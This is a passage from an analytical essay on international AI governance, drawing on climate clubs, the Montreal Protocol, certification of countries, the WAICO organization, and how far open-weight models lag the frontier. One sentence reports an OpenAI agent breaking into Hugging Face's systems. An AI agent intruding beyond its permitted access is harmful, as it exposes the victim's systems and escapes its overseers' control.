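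The very strict rule costs only $10 million more, but it drives every laboratory out of the body. When the fifth laboratory leaves, membership becomes worth $70 million to the fourth, which would have stayed for $80 million but now leaves too. Its departure drives out the third, and the rest follow in the same way.

One remedy is to award two grades of certificate. All five laboratories would follow the basic rule, and the four willing ones would follow the strict rule in return for the higher grade. Total risk would fall to 3.4 points, as long as the higher grade was worth at least $25 million a year more than the basic one to each of the four. The other remedy is to penalize laboratories that stay out. Under the strict rule, a penalty of slightly more than $15 million a year would keep the fifth laboratory in.

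### A climate club with a tariff

The Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed a penalty of this kind for countries that refuse to help limit climate change. He started from the Kyoto Protocol, an emissions treaty that did not penalize countries outside it. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) imagined an agreement whose members all keep the price of emitting carbon dioxide above a set minimum. They also charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of how much carbon was emitted in making it.

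To test the idea, he built a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Each region joins the club if joining raises its income, and a club is stable only if no group of regions would gain by joining or leaving. He tried minimum carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton, with tariffs from 0 to 10 percent.

Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 1 percent brought in nine of the 15 regions, and a tariff of 2 or 3 percent brought in all of them. At $50, a tariff of 6 percent brought in 13. At $100, some regions stayed out even at 10 percent. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower global average carbon price than the $50 target, because so many regions preferred to pay the tariff. The strict rule in the laboratory example can fail in the same way.

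A tariff has an advantage over expelling a useful member because those who impose it can profit from it. In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other rich countries have joined at a carbon price of $25 a ton and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would cost it $8.2 billion a year with no tariff, but with a 4 percent tariff it would be $44.1 billion a year better off joining than staying out. Of that $44.1 billion, $36.7 billion comes from tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders.

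The main criticism is that the model assumes nobody retaliates. Nordhaus wanted countries to amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but countries outside the club would have little reason to agree. Judging by his figures, the incentive could survive some retaliation. Even if retaliation wiped out the whole $36.7 billion, the United States would still be $7.4 billion a year better off inside the club. But a wider trade war could easily cost more than that, and he warned that the danger to the trading system might outweigh the benefits.

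### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. From 1990 its parties could not import the main controlled chemicals, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then used in refrigerators and spray cans, from these countries. From 1993 they could not export them there either. They also agreed to ban imports from these countries of listed products that contained the chemicals, including refrigerators and air conditioners. A country outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the treaty's rules.

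By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), attributes much of this to the treaty's trade restrictions. Once most large economies belonged, a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and customers. The treaty also took effect only after countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so the threat was substantial from the start. Duncan Brack, in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), cites South Korea, which had expanded its production of CFCs but joined in 1992 after seeing that it could be shut out of Western markets.

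But the treaty's parties also offered developing countries money to join. In 1990 they set up a fund to help these countries switch to other chemicals, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made compliance cheaper. The trade restrictions mattered to some governments, but nobody knows how many would have joined without the money.

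The parties also considered banning goods that outsiders had made with the chemicals but that no longer contained them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. Customs officers can check a refrigerator for CFCs, but a circuit board carries no trace of the solvent that cleaned it.

### Certifying countries

The same problem would arise under the best-known plan to apply this method to AI. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify governments instead of companies. Participating countries would refuse to import goods made using AI from an uncertified country at any point in the supply chain. They could also refuse to export specialized chips to such countries. A careless laboratory would then endanger its whole country's trade, giving its government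 a strong reason to regulate it.

An aircraft part designed with uncertified AI looks like any other, so the import ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on CFCs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products. The ban would work better on direct sales of access to a model, where the buyer at least knows who the supplier is. The export controls are more promising. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that under most proposed treaties, the computing power used to train a model would determine whether it is regulated. One reason is that computing power depends on physical chips from a few suppliers, so governments can detect, measure and withhold it.

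To deal with members who would rather not punish anyone, Trager and colleagues also suggest that a country keep its own certificate only if its laws contain the import and export bans. Enforcement would then happen by default, whereas under most treaties governments have to organize it.

This stronger version would be harder to launch. Trager and colleagues warn that if a major market left, others might follow, as the laboratories do in the example. The United States might not qualify at first, because the standards they sketch would require a government to license frontier models, the firms that train them and large data centers, and no American law does this. Without the United States, the organization would have to threaten the country where most of the leading laboratories are based, and that country could retaliate.

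### A rival club of states

An excluded country might also turn to another group. On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, Chinese state news agency, 2026). *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia among the members. By November, China had ratified the agreement and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026).

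Shortly before the organization was founded, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared its proposed design with 14 other international arrangements for AI. The Western-led ones generally admitted countries that shared certain values, and concentrated on safety and rights. WAICO was to be open to any sovereign state, whatever its values, and would put economic development first. No existing organization combined these features. Guey and colleagues also found that WAICO had fewer of the working parts of an institution, such as a budget and voting rules, than nearly all the others.

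For now WAICO is a weak outside option. It does not appear to certify laboratories or penalize outsiders, and a country such as Brazil could belong to both WAICO and a Western safety club. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, which would hardly make up for losing American chips or European customers. WAICO would become a more serious rival if its members could get Chinese chips and models on good terms, or if they began to recognize their own safety certificates.

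Exclusive clubs may also drive countries toward WAICO. At its launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", Xinhua reported. A government that has no say in a club's rules has less reason to help enforce them. Trager and colleagues propose that their organization give countries without frontier laboratories seats on its board and inspect companies for governments that can't afford to. These benefits might attract poorer countries more cheaply than penalties could, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did.

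### Rules for those who supply the model

A single country can act without a treaty by regulating the companies that bring an outsider's model to its customers. Thomas proposes this for the United States. Foreign laboratories would have to follow the rules of his proposed self-regulatory organization (SRO) but could not vote on them, partly because foreign nationals can't get the security clearances that some of the tests require. If a foreign laboratory kept its weights private, cloud companies and resellers could not offer its model until the SRO had certified the American version.

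Open-weight models need a different rule because a developer that gives its model away has little reason to pay for an American test. Thomas would put the duty on the company that deploys the model. The government supervisor would test open-weight models at public expense and keep a registry of those that passed. A company could deploy only a registered model, and would have to declare, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. If a model failed, anyone who wanted to use it could submit a corrected version and pay for another test.

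The registry would prevent a lot of duplicated work. If 500 companies each spent $200,000 testing the same model, they would spend $100 million in total to answer the same question.

Thomas concedes that determined users will still get foreign models. He expects the rules to work mainly on businesses, which account for most use and, in his view, much of the risk. His view of the risk seems right for accidents, such as a bank's AI agent deleting its records, but is less convincing for deliberate misuse, since a criminal running a downloaded model on rented or stolen computers will ignore the registry. The rules would therefore mainly control the users who were already the most likely to be careful.

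American policy has not gone this far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated banning open models over the summer and decided against it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews reportedly cover closed models but not open ones. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agent broke in.

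### How far behind open-weight models are

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up limits what a governance body can achieve by controlling closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the scores of the best open-weight models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

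Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research organization, reported in the spring that open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Alexander Barry, found a larger gap in hacking and related skills. CAISI, the US government's testing center, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this model, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December. Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared them with private tests and concluded that they understate it by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Kimi, it would be about six months behind.

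Suppose a body makes its members block a new hacking technique in their models, and every member obeys for fear of expulsion. If open-weight models are six months behind, an attacker may be able to download the same ability, without the safeguards, after that delay. That time is still valuable because it gives defenders what AISI calls "preparation time", in which those with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses. But the body has only delayed the danger, and software that nobody repairs in time will still be exposed.

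The gap also limits how strict the body can be. If a test delayed each member's release by 30 days and did not slow anyone else, it would use up about a third of the members' 93-day lead over Kimi. The loss would probably be smaller, because some developers of open-weight models distill closed ones, so a later release would delay them too. Still, if a rule took away most of the members' lead, customers would switch to cheaper models that the body had never tested, and membership would be worth less.

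Thomas's registry could reduce this pressure. If Kimi failed its test and Ergo passed, the best open-weight model that American businesses could legally use would be about six months behind the frontier instead of three. Members could then accept stricter rules. But excluding Kimi would also protect them from a competitor, so the supervisor would need to show that Kimi had failed for safety reasons.

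A body could make good use of a short lead by reserving its most expensive rules for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. When an open-weight model gains one of those abilities, the body could review the rule and drop it if it no longer prevented much harm. It should not drop these rules automatically, because far more people can open a chatbot than can run a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, and a safeguard that stops only less skilled attackers may still be worth its cost.
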